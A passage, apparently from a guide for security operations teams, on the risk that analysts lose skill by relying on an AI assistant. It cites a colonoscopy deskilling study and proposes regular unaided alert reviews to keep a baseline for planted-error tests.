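An analyst can catch the assistant's errors only by investigating without it, and analysts who rarely do so may lose the skill. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations performed without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

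The doctors were experienced, so poor training can't explain the decline. But the study compared two periods and did not assign the software at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of it. Security analysts may also respond differently, since an investigation relies more on searching and less on rapid visual judgement.

A SOC can guard against the same loss by having each analyst spend two hours a week on alerts with the assistant switched off. At 15 minutes per alert, that is about eight alerts, one of which could be a known attack. For a team of ten, this takes 20 hours a week and produces about 130 unaided decisions on known attacks every quarter. These decisions also provide a baseline for the planted-error tests, because they show how many attacks the same analysts miss when the assistant hasn't given them a wrong verdict. If that number rises from one quarter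 to the next, the team is losing skill or the attacks are getting harder. Repeating a few of the earlier attacks with analysts who haven't seen them would help to tell which.
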